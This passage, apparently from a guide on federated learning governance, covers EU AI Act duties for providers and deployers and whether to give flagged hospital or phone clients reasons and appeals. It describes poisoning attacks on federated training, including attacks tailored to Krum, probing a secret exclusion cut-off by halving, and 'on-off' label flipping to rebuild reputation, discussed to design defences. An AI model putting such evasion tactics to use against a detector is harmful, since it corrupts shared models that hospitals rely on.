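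Both articles mainly bind the provider, the organisation that develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name. Article 26 also requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to competent people. A hospital doesn't become a provider merely by sending updates, but it may be a deployer if it uses the finished model. In a federation without a lead organisation, the members should agree in advance who the provider is.

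These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", *The National Law Review*, July 2026).

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them and that rely on a high-risk system's output. A hospital is unlikely to qualify when the server excludes its update. If clients are to receive reasons and a chance to appeal, the federation will probably have to promise both in its own agreement.

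### Giving reasons and hearing appeals

Giving a client the reason for a flag is useful in practice because the client often has the evidence that reviewers lack. If the client is a hospital, for example, only the hospital knows whether it treats unusual patients or has a faulty export script, and it can't investigate a flag it doesn't know about. A specific notice, such as "Your model confuses diagnoses 12 and 13, so please check those codes," could save it days of work. If the hospital finds and corrects an error, the federation keeps a useful client.

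Fairness is another reason for human review. A hospital may have spent a lot of money to join, and exclusion can leave it with a worse model for its own patients. Appeals also help the federation assess its detector, which needs changing if reviewers uphold most appeals by specialist hospitals.

The main objection to telling clients why they were flagged is that attackers can use the information too. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks tailored to particular aggregation rules, including Krum. In one, the attacker estimates where honest updates would take the model, then looks for an update that pushes it the other way despite the defence. A notice that gave the rule, the client's score and the cut-off would make such an attack easier.

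Withholding reasons gives only limited protection, however, because the flag itself reveals information. Suppose a detector excludes any update longer than a secret cut-off between 0 and 16. An attacker that can tell whether the server accepted its update could submit one of length 8, then one of 4 or 12, and keep halving the range. After four rounds, it would know the cut-off to within 1. A notice giving the exact cut-off would save the attacker those four rounds. A cut-off that changes every round is harder to find this way, but the exact figure for a past round is also less useful.

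A federation can reduce the risk by adjusting how much detail it gives each type of client. Ten hospitals have contracts, known staff and reputations to protect, so the server could tell a flagged hospital which classes were affected and share the results of a trial model, while keeping the exact cut-off and the reference images secret. An independent reviewer could see everything. Anonymous phone users can create new accounts, so they might receive only a general notice that an update wasn't used, with advice to install the latest version of the app. Each hospital's explanation should go only to that hospital, because it can reveal private information about patients.

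A successful appeal shouldn't immediately restore a client's full influence. Li and colleagues' survey describes "on-off" label flipping, in which an attacker behaves honestly until it has built a good reputation, attacks for a while, and then behaves honestly again to recover that reputation. Such an attacker could win an appeal with a good update. The server could restore the client's weight in steps and keep testing trial models with and without its updates. If the client is an honest specialist hospital, the reviewer should also record why its updates are unusual, so that it doesn't have to appeal again whenever the detector flags it for the same reason.
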